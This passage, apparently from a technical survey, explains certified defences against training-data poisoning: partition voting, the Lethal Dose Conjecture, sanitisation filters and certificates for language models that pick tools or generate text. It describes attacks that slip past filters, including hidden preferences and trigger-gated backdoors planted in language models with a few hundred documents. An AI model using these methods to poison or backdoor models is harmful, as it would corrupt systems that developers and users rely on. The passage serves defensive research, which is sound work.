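On CIFAR-10 with d = 32, the share of test images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and accuracy without poisoning stayed at about 70%, but the developer had to train 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gains on the digit and traffic-sign datasets were also between three and five percentage points.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These defences do best on tasks that a model can learn from few examples. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed that this is true of every possible defence. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input reliably, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones on that input. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the clean distribution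 and can both add and remove examples.

The reasoning is simplest for a pure memorisation task, with m equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated. A learner must have seen an input to classify it, and seeing a given input takes about m examples, so n is about m. A training set of N examples therefore contains about N/m, or about N/n, copies of each input. An attacker who relabels all the copies of one input removes all the information about its label.

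Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this task and for one in which the learner already knows how the inputs divide into k groups and only has to match each group to its label. For classes that form overlapping Gaussian clouds, they proved a lower bound on n and a matching limit on the poisoned share. This result supports the conjecture only if n is close to that lower bound.

When labels are noisy, n can be much larger than the minimum. For example, if a coin lands heads 49.5% of the time, a learner needs about 10,000 tosses to identify the more common side with 84% confidence. For a record of a million tosses, N/n is 100, but if the learner simply counts the whole record, an attacker would have to turn about 5,000 tails into heads to reverse the majority. This gap widens as the coin gets closer to fair. The conjecture therefore can't hold with the same constant factor for every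 noisy task, though it may still be a good guide when clean labels are nearly always right.

If the conjecture holds for a task, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. With n examples in each part there are N/n parts, and if the correct label has a clear lead, the vote tolerates a fixed fraction of that number. For parts of 1,000 examples and a 70–30 vote:

| Training examples (N) | Parts | Changes tolerated | Share of the data |
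|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.02% |

The number of poisoned examples that a voting defence can withstand grows in proportion to the dataset, because more clean data adds models without the backdoor to the vote, and the attacker has to corrupt more models to overturn the result. The share it can withstand stays the same, so more data gives no extra protection against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data. Without a defence, even the number may not grow, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 documents at every dataset size they tested.

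The conjecture also suggests that developers can strengthen a defence by finding models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on altered copies of each image, a technique called data augmentation. Their models then reached the same accuracy with half as many images on CIFAR-10 and between a quarter and a third as many on traffic signs. They could therefore divide the training set into smaller parts at the same accuracy, which roughly doubled the number of changes the defence tolerated on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs.

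### How many changes does it take to corrupt one model?

DPA's certificate assumes that a single poisoned example can make a model give any answer, which is very cautious when each model is trained on thousands of examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each model's vote, then find the fewest label changes that would overturn the ensemble's prediction. Suppose ten models agree, and altering any one vote takes 40 label changes. The attacker has to alter at least five votes, which takes 200 label changes, so the prediction is safe against at least 199. DPA's certificate would guarantee safety against only four or five.

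With this method, dividing the training data into a few large parts can work better than dividing it into many small ones. On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified image tolerated 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it tolerated 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. In further tests, a single model trained on all the data often had higher certified accuracy than a vote among models trained on separate parts, which suggests that dividing the data can lose some of a model's natural resistance to poisoning.

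Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 on CIFAR-10, more than the 219 here, with a different kind of model. The new certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model, and they apply only to changed labels. For attackers who can also add or alter inputs, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe voting among models trained on separate parts of the data as the best certified defence.

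*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) belongs to a line of work that certifies a single model by calculating how far permitted tampering could move its parameters during training. The paper describes this approach as complementary to voting. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a method of this type gave much weaker guarantees than their own on CIFAR-10.

Voting also works for some data whose examples depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to graphs, such as networks of linked documents. The method assigns each link to a part based on the features of the two items the link connects, so altering one link affects only one part.

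### Removing suspicious examples

Data sanitisation, which deletes examples that look unusual and trains one model on the rest, needs less computation than DPA. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an upper bound on how far an attacker can still raise the model's average loss, whereas DPA's certificate protects individual predictions.

The argument starts from any fixed model. Its average loss on the clean data is known, and the filter limits how large its loss on a poisoned example can be. If the attacker adds poison until it makes up a share η of the data, the fixed model's total loss, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most

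clean loss + (η/(1 − η)) · (largest loss on any example that passes the filter).

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total can't be higher than the fixed model's, and neither can its loss on the clean data alone. Suppose the fixed model has a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filter. If the attacker adds 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones (η = 23%), the bound on the trained model's clean loss is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

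Steinhardt and colleagues search for the fixed model that gives the lowest bound, and the search also produces an attack that often comes close to that bound. The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test loss are similar and that the filter removes few important clean examples. It also requires a loss with no misleading local minima, which excludes most neural networks. Calculating the bound requires clean data, so it is useful for comparing defences in advance but can't certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

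The first filter tested was given the true centre of each class and removed examples far from it. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, no attempted attack raised a linear classifier's error above 4% when it had to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, or dogs and fish. The certified limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. On film reviews, only three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, many irrelevant to whether a review was positive, so an attacker had many ways to do harm without placing poisoned examples far from the centre.

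A real filter is much weaker because it has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. At the higher dose, the attacker could move the estimated centres and get more harmful examples through. The error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish. The certified loss remained low with at most five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common types of filter. The filters stopped every existing attack tested, but not new attacks designed to evade them. An attacker who coordinates the poisoned examples can make each one look normal, so a filter that has stopped only older attacks may give developers false confidence.

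### Language models

Filters have the same weakness on language-model data. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences against their attack, which gives a model a hidden preference through ordinary-looking answers. In one defence, a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked removed suspicious answers, and in another, a language model reworded every answer. None of the defences stopped the attack consistently, though the basic ones did stop more conventional poisoning. In the main experiments, every answer in the dataset came from the attacker's model, so any answers that passed a filter were still poisoned. Audits of the finished models sometimes found the preference, but were less successful when it appeared only after a trigger.

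Voting wouldn't solve this problem either. The attack's strength depends on the poisoned share, and if 40% of the dataset is poisoned, about 40% of each part is too.

Certificates are more useful against an attacker who can plant only a limited number of examples. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to a language model that picks software tools to carry out requests. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 parts. The models could agree so closely after only 100 examples each because they all started from the same pretrained model. The vote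 chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

Longer answers are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. The models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, then vote on the next, so flipping the closest vote is enough to change the passage. Ghitu and Wicker tested this on preference data split into 20 parts, using models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Their strongest method certified the first eight tokens of an answer on average against one changed example, but only about one token against nine.

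Certifying that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful answer is easier than certifying that they can't change the answer at all. Suppose eight of 20 models vote for one token, six for another and six for a third. An attacker can make the second token win by changing one or two votes. Making a token with no votes win takes at least five changes, because that token must overtake all three. For a chosen harmful text, the basic certificate covered about 20 to 25 tokens against one change, and eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

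The vote also did better against an actual attack than its certificate guarantees. No certificate for a vote with 20 parts can cover more than ten changes. When Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to make models promote a chosen name, such as Tesla, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models and less than 6% of the time against the vote.

Running 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although a developer with enough hardware could run them in parallel. These certificates also cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. If an attacker poisoned the original model's pretraining data, every copy would inherit the effects, so even a unanimous vote would not show that the answer was unaffected.

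Certifying pretraining in the same way would reduce accuracy far more. To guarantee that 250 planted documents can't change an answer, a developer must split the training data into at least 500 parts, even if all the models agree. Splitting the text that Souly and colleagues used for their 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts would leave about 520 million tokens in each. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of only 26 million parameters.
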